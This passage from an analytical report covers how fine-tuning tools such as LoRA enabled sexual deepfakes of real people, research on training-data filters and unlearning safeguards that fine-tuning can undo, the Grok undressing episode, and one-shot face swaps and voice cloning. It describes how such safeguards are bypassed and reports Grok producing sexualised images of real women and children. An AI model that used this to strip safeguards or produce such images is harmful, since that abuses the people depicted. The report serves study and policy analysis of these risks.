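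The process took about five minutes on one A100 GPU. Ruiz and colleagues at Google used Imagen, a model the public could not download. But they published the method, and a programmer outside the company soon adapted it to Stable Diffusion and released the code.

The paper is weaker evidence about human faces than its fame suggests, because its 30 test subjects were 21 objects and nine pets. People notice small errors in a familiar face that they would miss in a dog. But the model had been trained on far more images of human faces than of backpacks, and it needs fewer photographs of a subject when similar ones are common in its training data. One dog scored 0.80 from a single photograph and 0.88 from four, while a backpack rose from 0.49 to only 0.60. The makers of popular models of real people cite between 20 and about 200 photographs, so a good human likeness probably takes more than five,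 but far fewer than the thousands that a face swap required.

Ruiz and colleagues also trained the model on four pictures of a cat taken from the front, then had it draw the cat from behind, from above and from below. The model filled in the missing views from what cats generally look like. In the same way, a model trained on holiday photographs of someone's face can draw the rest of their body, but it will make that body up. This does little to protect the person, because a viewer can't tell which parts are made up.

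Later methods no longer needed separate training for each subject. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes FastComposer, which adds a network that processes the reference photographs directly, and UniPortrait, which works similarly for portraits of one or several people.

### LoRA and the small file

DreamBooth changes all of the model's weights, which takes more graphics memory than most hobbyists had in 2022 and produces a complete new model of several gigabytes for every subject. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that produces only an add-on file, greatly reduced both problems. Hu, Shen and colleagues designed it at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021), and others later applied it to images.

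Most of a network's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much narrower matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 numbers. If B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,024, their product has the same shape as W and can be added to it. But B and A together contain only 16,384 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. The shared dimension of 8 is called the "rank" of the add-on. Training starts with B full of zeros, so the add-on has no effect at first.

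Each of the 1,024 rows of BA has to be a mixture of the same eight rows of A. Hu and colleagues suspected that this restricted form would be enough, because adapting a trained network to a new task mostly needs a few coordinated shifts. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a rank of one or two was sometimes enough even for matrices 12,288 numbers wide. The same reasoning plausibly applies to faces, because an image model that can already draw skin, eyes and noses needs only a small correction to draw a particular person.

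The savings grow with the size of the model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell less, from 1,200 gigabytes to 350, because the unchanged base model still has to be loaded. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35,000.

The add-ons were easy to share because they were small. If every matrix in a four-gigabyte image model shrank to 1.6% of its size, the add-on would be about 65 megabytes, which downloads in seconds on a good connection. Anyone with the base model can collect hundreds of these files and switch between them. The creator can share an add-on without handing over the photographs, the training software or any knowledge of how to use that software.

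Whoever downloads an add-on for a face chooses the prompt. A fan may publish one to put an actor in a space suit, and a stranger may use the same file to make pornographic images of the same actor.

### Models of real people on two websites

Hawkins and colleagues counted publicly downloadable models of real people, starting with every model tagged "Celebrity" by its creator on Civitai, a model host popular for image generation. Between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024, users uploaded 34,439 of these models and downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. By December 2024, nearly 2,400 new ones appeared each month.

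The researchers labelled 15,349 models by hand, all from the Stable Diffusion or Flux families on Civitai and Hugging Face, and all with a minimum number of downloads. (Flux is a newer open-weight family from Black Forest Labs.) About 2,080 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. The 96% comes from this smaller set, although the paper's abstract reads as if it applied to all of the nearly 35,000 models. The larger collection probably has a similar imbalance, since 6,883 of its models were tagged "female" and only 99 were tagged "male".

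The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models accounted for about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total, so demand was spread across models of thousands of people. More than a thousand of the models had tags that connected the person with Instagram, and some depicted people who were hardly celebrities. Supply was more concentrated. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded such a model, one had uploaded 975, while half had uploaded only one each. Together they received roughly $1,500 in tips on the site, so tips can have motivated few of them.

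Flux arrived in August 2024, and uploads jumped that month. Models of real people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models that the researchers labelled but 29% of the Flux models. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning. The timing supports this explanation, but a young site could also have grown for other reasons.

These figures don't show how many images were made, because someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make ten thousand pictures with it. The study also doesn't cover models that people kept or shared privately, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the worst material to be among those.

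The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could judge a model's purpose only from its name, tags and description. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% carried the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude". Civitai's rules allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual images of them, so creators had a good reason to leave such tags off. The low share of explicit tags is therefore poor evidence that few people used the models for sexual images, though a "sexy" tag doesn't prove that anyone used a model that way.

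Hawkins and colleagues also did not test whether 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes are enough to make such a model, as creators and tutorials claim.

### Forty million pictures

Wagner and Cetinic studied the same site over the same period but included the pictures users posted there. Their data covers 40.6 million images and 231,252 models, of which about 221,000 were add-ons.

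The share of posted images rated above the site's safest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% by the end of December 2024. The next level up includes revealing clothes and violence, so these images were not necessarily all pornographic. The site assigns its ratings partly with Amazon's Rekognition, and such classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. These errors could inflate the share in both years, but they would not easily explain why it nearly doubled.

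A random sample of about 40,000 images contained roughly six women for every man, according to software that guesses sex from appearance. The researchers also gave the site's ten most downloaded complete models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The models mostly showed women nude and often showed men in professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models had the same bias, but less strongly. Some of the ten were built for sexual content, so the results reflect what people on the site were using rather than what fine-tuning does in general.

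The captions may be part of the cause. Training an add-on requires a caption for each picture, and most people let software write them. Among the add-ons whose captions Wagner and Cetinic could read, more than 70% had captions that matched tagging programs based on an anime image board with a large sexual vocabulary. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual term in them, and 5.6% had terms for sexualised depictions of children. Tagging programs can apply such terms wrongly, so these figures measure only the captions, not the pictures themselves.

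The site had marked 33,804 of the add-ons, or 15%, as imitating a real person. This is close to the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found, but the two studies are not independent, since both relied on the same website's labels and must have counted many of the same files. Wagner and Cetinic also counted the people imitated. They used language software to extract names from the file titles, some of which creators had disguised with odd spellings, and ended up with 16,078 people. Actors were the largest group, followed by pornographic performers among women and public figures among men.

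The rise in sexual images in this study is not a rise in sexual deepfakes, because many of the site's pictures show cartoon characters or people who don't exist, and the site's rules kept out explicit pictures of real people. People who made such pictures at home had no reason to post them there.

### The barrier in 2019 and in 2024

In 2019 the reporter Timothy B. Lee spent $552 to put an android's face onto Mark Zuckerberg. The table compares that project with a 2024 add-on for one person's face.

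| | Face swap, 2019 | Making an add-on, 2024 | Using a published add-on, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Collecting and cleaning footage, training a network, blending the result | Choosing photographs and following a tutorial | Installing a program and typing a prompt |
| Time | Two weeks, including a week of training | 15 minutes of training at best | A short download, then seconds per picture |
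| Money | $552 | Nothing with a suitable card, or about eight cents for 15 minutes of rented compute at an October 2026 price | Nothing with a suitable card |
| Data about the target | 2,598 pictures of one face and 2,224 of the other | About 20 to 200 photographs | None |
| Access to the tool | Free program, rented machine | Free base model and training software | The same base model, plus the add-on from a model host |

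The table exaggerates the fall somewhat, because Lee made a video while the add-on makes still pictures, and because it compares a beginner's bill with a tutorial's best case. Even if an add-on took a whole day of rented compute, it would cost only about $8 at the same price.

The last column shows a bigger change. Before 2022, people who could not make a fake had to find someone who would, and usually paid for each video. Once one person has made and published an add-on, thousands of others can use it to make their own pictures without asking anyone.

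An ordinary social media account now holds enough photographs to make an add-on. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over AI-generated "porn influencers". One plaintiff, a personal assistant in Arizona who waited tables at weekends, had posted pictures of herself with friends by the pool.

Altering photographs before posting them has so far given no more lasting protection against image generators than against face recognition. Wagner and Cetinic report that such changes worked against early versions of Stable Diffusion but work less well on Flux, and that most fail against LoRA fine-tuning. Researchers have designed newer methods to resist fine-tuning, but must keep updating them as the models change.

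Restricting access would have been the easiest way to make misuse harder again, because nearly all the published add-ons for real people's faces were on one website, Civitai. The site banned them in May 2025, but by then people had downloaded them about 15 million times, and it could not delete those copies.

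## 2022 to 2026: safeguards inside the models, and the argument over open release

A developer loses control of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Between 2022 and 2026, developers and researchers tried to build in this protection, either by keeping sexual pictures out of the training data or by changing a finished model so that it no longer produced such pictures. These measures made sexual fakes harder to produce but did not prevent them. People still disagree about how useful the measures are when older models can be easily downloaded.

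### Filters that come with the download

Many image generators have filters, separate programs that check the user's prompt or the finished picture. The operator of a hosted model runs these filters on its own computers, so users can only try to get past them by rewording their prompts. Users of an open-weight model can remove the filters, as they could with the classifier supplied with the first Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues therefore concentrate on safeguards that are harder to remove.

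Nobody can delete the weights in this way, because the model needs them to draw anything. If a model has never learned to draw naked people, the user has to either teach it, which takes pictures, processor time and some skill, or find a version that somebody else has already taught.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI tried this in November 2022, three months after its first release. It trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web, after filtering them with a detector that estimated how likely each one was to be unsafe. The model card in Microsoft's online catalogue gives a cut-off of 0.1 and describes it as conservative, meaning that the developers discarded even some pictures the detector rated as probably safe.

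The company was mainly worried that its model could produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, so one trained on both pictures of children and pornography may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users the company had to give up either the pictures of children or the pornography.

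Some users called this censorship. The Decoder quotes a Discord moderator who argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain things. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the model on sexual content themselves, so he never claimed the filter would make such images impossible to generate.

Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for sexual content connected with each generation of Stable Diffusion.

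| | Version 1 (August 2022) | Version 2 (November 2022) | SDXL (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer filter out sexual pictures? | Largely not | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Models labelled as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per 100 others | 49 | 20 | 69 |
| Hits for three sexual search terms | More than 179,000 | 128 | More than 300,000 |

They call this a success for data filtering, while allowing that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may also have contributed.

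### How much of the difference the filter explains

Version 2 was unpopular for non-sexual content too. The ratios in the table imply about 75,700 non-sexual models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. Version 1 had 199 times as many sexual models as version 2, and 81 times as many other models. Relative to other models, sexual ones fell by about 59%, a real difference but much smaller than the raw counts of 37,075 and 186 suggest.

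Users had several reasons to dislike version 2. It used a new text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, and Willison notes in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* that many old tricks for getting good pictures stopped working. It was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating particular artists, which Mostaque blamed on the encoder rather than the filter, according to Meyer. A model that draws celebrities badly is less useful for making fakes of them, whatever its training data contained.

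But the 59% probably understates the filter's effect, because the filter also helped make version 2 unpopular. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) admits that the company had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. People who wanted sexual pictures had no reason to switch to version 2, and those who stayed with version 1 had no reason to make even harmless add-ons for version 2. The filter's effect therefore lies between a fall of 59% and the whole difference, and the counts cannot narrow that range.

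In version 2.1, released within weeks, Stability AI loosened the filter so that it wrongly rejected fewer pictures but still removed adult content, and brought back many of the old prompts. The counts for version 2 include 2.1, so fixing some of the other complaints did not win users back. They may have stayed away because of the missing sexual content, or because they had already settled on version 1.

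SDXL adds less evidence than it seems to. Its technical report gives no details about sexual pictures in the training data, and Kamachee and colleagues rely partly on how people used the model to infer that Stability AI had gone back to including them. The same usage is therefore not independent proof that the training data caused that usage.

The search hits are a cruder measure than the model counts because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results, one picture can match several search terms, and there is no matching count of harmless pictures to correct for popularity. Neither measure counts NCII directly, since many of the sexual pictures on Civitai do not show real people. Kamachee and colleagues assume that models popular for sexual content in general are also popular for NCII, which is plausible but hard to check without looking for the abusive material.

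Version 1 also remained available. The comparison shows that people who wanted sexual pictures mostly did not retrain a filtered model when an unfiltered one was just as easy to download. It cannot show how many would have given up if every model had been filtered, or whether version 2 reduced the total number of sexual fakes.

### What a determined user can put back

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering more directly in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data had been filtered to remove pictures of children, rather than counting what people had done with different models.

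They treat safety as a game between a developer and an attacker who wants a certain kind of picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one attempt in five works, for example, 14 attempts give a 96% chance of success. The total time the attacker needs is

time to alter the model + (time per attempt × number of attempts)

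An attacker usually cannot alter the weights of a hosted model, so to protect it the developer has to make a successful attack take an enormous number of attempts. With an open-weight model, the attacker can alter the weights first and then succeed easily. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that altering the weights should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

The filters fell far short of this. The best of more than 20 methods for detecting children found 94% of the pictures that contained them, but also wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. If 7% of a collection of two billion pictures showed children, the method would miss about 8.5 million of those.

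For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers could not test for CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results. The filtered models were still highly likely to produce such a picture within 12 prompts, though the children looked older. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection, and it could restore the filtered concept even if the filter had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters of this kind offer limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight models.

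The filter also damaged ordinary uses. The models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and they had trouble drawing young women in response to prompts such as "mother". A more drastic filter works better, at least against prompting. When developers of an earlier model removed every picture of a person from its training data, nobody on the team could get it to draw people, but few users would want a model with that limitation.

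Creţu and colleagues' conclusion of "no protection" is hard to reconcile with Kamachee and colleagues' claim that filtering substantially raises the barrier to misuse, although both groups agree that fine-tuning can undo it. Creţu and colleagues consider a determined attacker, for whom an extra hour of processor time is trivial, while Kamachee and colleagues have in mind somebody who would never fine-tune a model. The filters also differed, since Stability AI removed sexual content, while Creţu and colleagues removed images of children from much smaller collections.

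However, only one person has to fine-tune the model and upload the result for everyone else. A training filter therefore protects against casual users only as long as model hosts also remove the versions that undo it.

### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

Developers can also use unlearning, which is further training that makes a model lose something it has learned, such as an artist's style or the ability to draw naked people. This takes much less compute than starting again with cleaner data, but the effects of the simpler methods do not last. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) took a model from which one such method had erased Van Gogh's style and fine-tuned it on pictures in that style. After 100 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, it could imitate Van Gogh again. The model was no harder to retrain than an ordinary one.

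The knowledge came back so fast because a model can stop drawing something and still contain information about it. A network passes information through many layers before it produces a picture, and those layers can contain information about the input that never reaches the output. Fine-tuning can make the model use that information again.

GIFT, the method that Abdalla and colleagues propose, therefore targets the layers as well as the output. For pictures of the unwanted concept, it minimises

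loss = −‖ε_θ(x, t) − ε‖² + β × (distance of the layers' signals from random noise)

The first part is the usual loss of a diffusion model, the error in predicting the noise, with a minus sign, so training makes the predictions worse instead of better. The second part scrambles the signals inside the network, and β sets its weight. These adjustments alternate with ordinary training on harmless pictures to keep the model useful. An earlier method, IMMA, resisted retraining about as well but badly damaged the model's ability to draw and learn harmless things.

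Abdalla and colleagues treated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GIFT and then tried to retrain it on pornography. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, the model still produced noise or failed pictures. Kamachee and colleagues cite this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps", but the test stopped there, so the protection might have failed soon afterwards or lasted much longer. In the Van Gogh test, the model stopped producing pure noise at around step 600 and began to copy its training pictures, although it still could not paint a new subject in the style.

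The number of steps is also a poor measure of the effort involved. A few thousand steps of fine-tuning took Creţu and colleagues well under an hour on one processor, whereas the original Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor-hours to train. The test with pornography used only 40 pictures, half for the defence and half for the attack. GIFT has so far dealt with only one unwanted concept at a time, and Abdalla and colleagues say that it does not guarantee immunity and that better adaptation methods might defeat it.

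GIFT is also designed to leave the model able to learn harmless subjects, which presumably include a person's face. The method could make it harder to put that face on a naked body, but it would not stop someone from making ordinary fakes of the person.

### Open-weight video models

By 2025, open-weight models could produce convincing short videos, and Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know which ones people used for sexual content. They selected all ten general-purpose families of video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before October 8, 2025. They then searched for each family by name on six Reddit forums, three general and three sexual, as well as on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models.

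For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the harmless ones. A ratio above 1 means that the model turned up more often in sexual contexts than its general popularity would predict. These are the four families they single out:

| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
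| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, exceeds 1 on every measure. Each of the others exceeds 1 on only one, so the case against them is weaker. LTX-Video hardly appeared on the sexual forums. Even for Wan, the last figure mostly reflects popularity, since Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the harmless ones.

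Wan is evidence against relying on filtering alone, because Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content from all of the model's training data. Alibaba described the filtering in one sentence and did not answer Kamachee and colleagues' request for details. The filter may have been too lenient, or users may have trained the model further on the kind of content that was removed. Civitai hosts thousands of add-ons that specialise video models for sexual content, and people have more reason to make them for a model that is already good at everything else.

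The other developers disclosed just as little. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for all ten families and wrote to every developer. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, saying that they had filtered the training data and tested the model for sexual content, but they did not explain how. Nvidia's report on Cosmos described tests for sexual content and CSAM. No developer mentioned unlearning, a trial period with restricted access, or testing how the model behaved after being deliberately fine-tuned for abuse. Five of the ten licences, not including Wan's, prohibited NCII.

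Developers who published nothing about safeguards may still have used some. CogVideoX's developers had apparently taken precautions that they never published, and Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language material, although some developers are based in non-English-speaking countries. But outsiders cannot find out which precautions work if developers do not say which they took. Detailed reports from 2026 on safeguards in open-weight image and video models are also hard to find.

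### Marginal risk

Whether to release a model openly is a separate question from how to make it safer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the answer depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. They criticize most research on the dangers of open-weight models for skipping this comparison. A study may show, for instance, that a model gives out dangerous information but not check whether a web search would do the same.

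Their framework has six steps, which they apply to NCII. They first identify the threat, which comes mostly from individuals and online groups who make sexual images of public figures or people they know. They then assess the risk without open-weight models. It was already considerable, because people had used photo editors for years and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women with older techniques. Existing defences were weak. Software for making fakes ran on home computers and had spread widely, so protection depended mainly on social networks and on StopNCII, a non-profit service that coordinates the removal of known images.

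In the fourth step, on marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues find that open-weight models added a good deal of risk. People could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and users without any expertise could then make pictures with the published result. There were also documented victims. On new defences, they judge that stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, since many run on a phone or laptop, but that hosts can and should crack down on models made for NCII. They end with the uncertainties. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released, and much of the sharing happens on encrypted or anonymous services.

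They conclude that open-weight models pose considerable marginal risk for NCII and that good defences seem hard to find. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because the paper is generally favourable to open release, and several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub.

The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it offers no way to weigh added harm against benefits such as research and competition, and that it does not cover unforeseen dangers. It also works poorly for successive releases. The first open-weight model that can make a convincing sexual video adds a lot of risk, but the next one of similar quality adds little because the first is already available. Each later developer can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, even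 as the tools keep improving.

### Whether restriction comes too late

Opponents of restriction argue that Stable Diffusion and Wan are on many private computers and no one can recall them, so a careful developer gives up useful abilities without protecting anyone. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it.

They reply that small obstacles put off many people. A substantial fraction of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, often with little technical skill, who may use whatever a search engine or app store offers but will not spend an evening setting up software. As evidence, they cite research on pirated films and music. Anyone can still find pirated copies with some effort, yet one review found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

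The comparison with piracy is suggestive but imperfect. Someone who can't find a pirated copy of a film can buy the film, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute and must give up or look elsewhere. The piracy research was also about links, so it supports making abusive models and apps harder to reach more directly than it supports filtering training data.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects, because users build tools, guides and habits around the first good model. For example, researchers found CSAM in the LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original.

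This also shows how little a later correction can do about an earlier release. But old models fall behind. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still pictures, and sharing it more widely won't make it a state-of-the-art video generator. If every developer of a new generation of models took precautions, most misuse would rely on older, worse tools for some time, until someone released a comparable model without safeguards. The effect of one company's restraint therefore depends largely on how long its competitors take to release something as good, and on how many users would bother to switch.

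The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and colleagues want hosts to remove models made for NCII, and Kamachee and colleagues do not want to ban powerful open-weight models. The two papers share a co-author, Stella Biderman. They leave open how much to demand of the developers of general-purpose models, a question that better evidence on how many people each obstacle deters would help to answer.

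### Grok

Grok is a hosted model, so users didn't have to download, fine-tune or install anything, and its operator, xAI, could see and block their requests. On December 29, 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, including by removing their clothes, according to The Independent. On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people.

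The figure of 3 million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 9. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to just over 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results.

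The sample was so large that chance could shift that total by only about 1%. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate of 1.8 million, or 41% of posts, counting only images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. The CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour, well above the peak of 7,751 an hour given in press reports, so those counts must have used different definitions or covered different images.

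The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is less certain because it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample, and chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not examine the original photographs or prompts or determine consent. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of NCII, and the number of victims is unknown.

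Even on the lowest estimate, the scale of this abuse is hard to match with open-weight models. Grok produced 4.6 million pictures of all kinds in 11 days, about a ninth of what Civitai's users posted in roughly two years. The comparison leaves out everything that people make at home and keep private, but it shows how much difference convenience makes. Harlan, Jo and Crockett, in *Mapping the Burden*, attribute the scale to X's decision to build image editing into its main interface. People could make the images and find an audience for them on the same site.

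xAI had the means to prevent this but apparently did not make it a priority. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, yet none of its three annual reports had mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

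Kamachee and colleagues' method had not revealed the danger either. In November 2025 they calculated a ratio of 0.58 for Grok's video generator on Reddit, which suggested it was less associated with sexual content than Wan. A month later, X launched the photo-editing feature. The ratio reflects past use, so it cannot account for later changes to a hosted product, which an operator can make overnight.

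DALL-E 2 and Grok were both hosted, but only Grok led to mass abuse. People widely used Stable Diffusion 1 for sexual pictures but not Stable Diffusion 2, although both were open. In each pair, the product with more precautions was misused less, though the products differed in many other ways. Openness matters most after something has gone wrong. X changed Grok for every user of its site within 16 days of launching the feature, while Stability AI could only release a new version and hope that people would switch.

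Being able to repair a hosted model helps little if the operator does it badly. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June that such pictures were still on the platform. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October, and the European Commission's investigation was open in early December.

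But when a company hosts a model, others can put pressure on that company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* that the British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court in July 2026 to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. If the court agrees, xAI can comply by changing a system it controls. Stability AI could not do the same for the copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers, even under a court order.

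## 2023 to 2026: live face swaps, copied voices and fraud

The image models of 2022 to 2024 needed about 20 or more photographs to learn a person's face, and they produced still pictures. A fraudster on a video call needs a face that moves and talks in real time. Pretrained face swappers can now produce one from a single photograph, and similar software can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. Criminals have used fake faces and voices to steal tens of millions of dollars at a time, but the public rarely learns which software they used.

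### A face swap from one photograph

The original deepfake method had to be trained separately for each pair of people (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, 2026). Newer programs are trained once on many people's faces and can then put any face onto any other. Most extract a compact description of the source's identity and feed it into the network that redraws the destination face, according to *ID-Eraser* (2026).

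That description is an embedding, the same list of numbers that face recognition software compares. In SimSwap, a free model from 2020, the recognition network ArcFace computes the embedding from one photograph of the source. An encoder compresses each frame of the destination video, the software adjusts the compressed frame to match the embedding, and a decoder draws the new face. The adjustment is called adaptive instance normalisation:

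adjusted x = σ_id × (x − μ) ÷ σ + μ_id

Here x is one channel of the compressed frame, a grid of numbers that records where a visual pattern appears. Subtracting the channel's average μ and dividing by its spread σ keeps the arrangement of high and low values but removes their original average and spread. The network calculates a new spread σ_id and a new average μ_id from the embedding. For example, if a channel holds the values 3 and 5, the first step turns them into −1 and 1. With a new spread of 2 and a new average of 10, they become 8 and 12. The arrangement, which carries the pose and expression, comes from the video, while the new average and spread come from the source's face.

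One photograph is enough because the embedding depends little on expression, lighting or angle. The swapper fills in what the photograph doesn't show, such as the person's profile, based on the faces it was trained on.

The recognition network also helps to train the swapper. The loss in the older programs never measured the swapped face. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *MobileFaceSwap*, describe one that does:

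identity loss = 1 − cos(embedding of the source, embedding of the swapped face)

The identity loss is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction, which means the recognition network matches both faces to the same person. Other parts of the training penalise unnatural pictures and changes to the destination's pose or expression. Without them, the face-swapping network could minimise the identity loss by copying the source's photograph.

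Face swapping next moved to live video. SimSwap needs 55.7 billion arithmetic operations per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is about 1.7 trillion operations a second, a small fraction of the rated speed of a 2020 gaming card. Xu and colleagues cut the number of operations per frame by a factor of more than 100. Their method uses the embedding once, to set the weights of a very small network, and then runs only that network on each frame. The small network swapped faces on a phone at 26 frames a second.

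Pirogov and Artemev (2025) report in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that the older method still gives better results, but that fraudsters particularly favour swaps that need no training. Both work for Sumsub, which sells identity checks, so they probably see many attempts, but they give no count. They also tested six free detectors on swapped pictures. Fewer than half had an AUC above 60%. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture, and guessing would score 50%. Commercial detectors, which they did not test, may do better.

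### A voice from five seconds of speech

Voice cloning works in much the same way. Jia, Zhang and colleagues built an early system at Google from three networks (*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, 2018). One of them, the speaker encoder, turns a recording into an embedding of 256 numbers that represents the speaker's voice, much as a face embedding represents a face.

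The synthesiser turns written text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. It receives the speaker's embedding at every step, so the same sentence comes out with a different pitch and tone for each speaker. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound.

The user can copy a new voice from about five seconds of speech without retraining the networks. The recording needs no transcript and doesn't have to contain any words from the new sentence. Separating the networks also made training data easier to collect. The encoder learned from noisy, untranscribed recordings of 18,000 people, while the synthesiser, which needs transcripts, learned from recordings of at most about 1,200.

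Jia and colleagues asked listeners to rate the results from 1 to 5. On one set of recordings, copies of voices not used to train the synthesiser scored 4.20 for naturalness, against 4.49 for real speech. The copies scored 3.28 for similarity to the person copied, while two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67 and recordings of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25. The copies' similarity score was therefore slightly less than halfway from the score for different people to the score for the same person.

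By July 2024 Microsoft had a voice-cloning system, VALL-E 2, that its developers considered too dangerous to release, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. A fraudster may not need such a capable system, because a parent who hears a frightened voice over a bad phone line is easier to fool than someone asked to compare voices.

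Jia and colleagues warned about impersonation, but they also hoped to give people who had lost their voices a natural way to speak again. These people may have only a few seconds of old audio of themselves.

### Fake job candidates

In April 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how quickly a beginner could create a fake job candidate for a live video interview. A researcher with no experience of image manipulation and little knowledge of deepfakes did it in 70 minutes. The researcher used free tools, an AI search engine and a five-year-old computer with a consumer graphics card. The slowest step was getting the altered video into the conferencing software.

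The researcher used a single picture of each person, none of whom exist. This is enough for this kind of fraud because the interviewer has never seen the candidate, so the face only has to look real. An applicant who fails the interview can also try again with a different face.

The fake broke down when the researcher passed a hand over the face, moved quickly or changed the lighting, and the lips lagged slightly behind the voice. In *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters*, Morse (2025) describes an interviewer who became suspicious and asked a candidate to hold a hand in front of their face, which the candidate refused to do.

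A test by Palo Alto Networks, which sells services that protect against fake employees, showed how quickly a beginner can get a live fake running. The company did not measure how many interviewers its fake candidate could fool. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that such a candidate could pass for a real person in a video interview, but the test did not show this.

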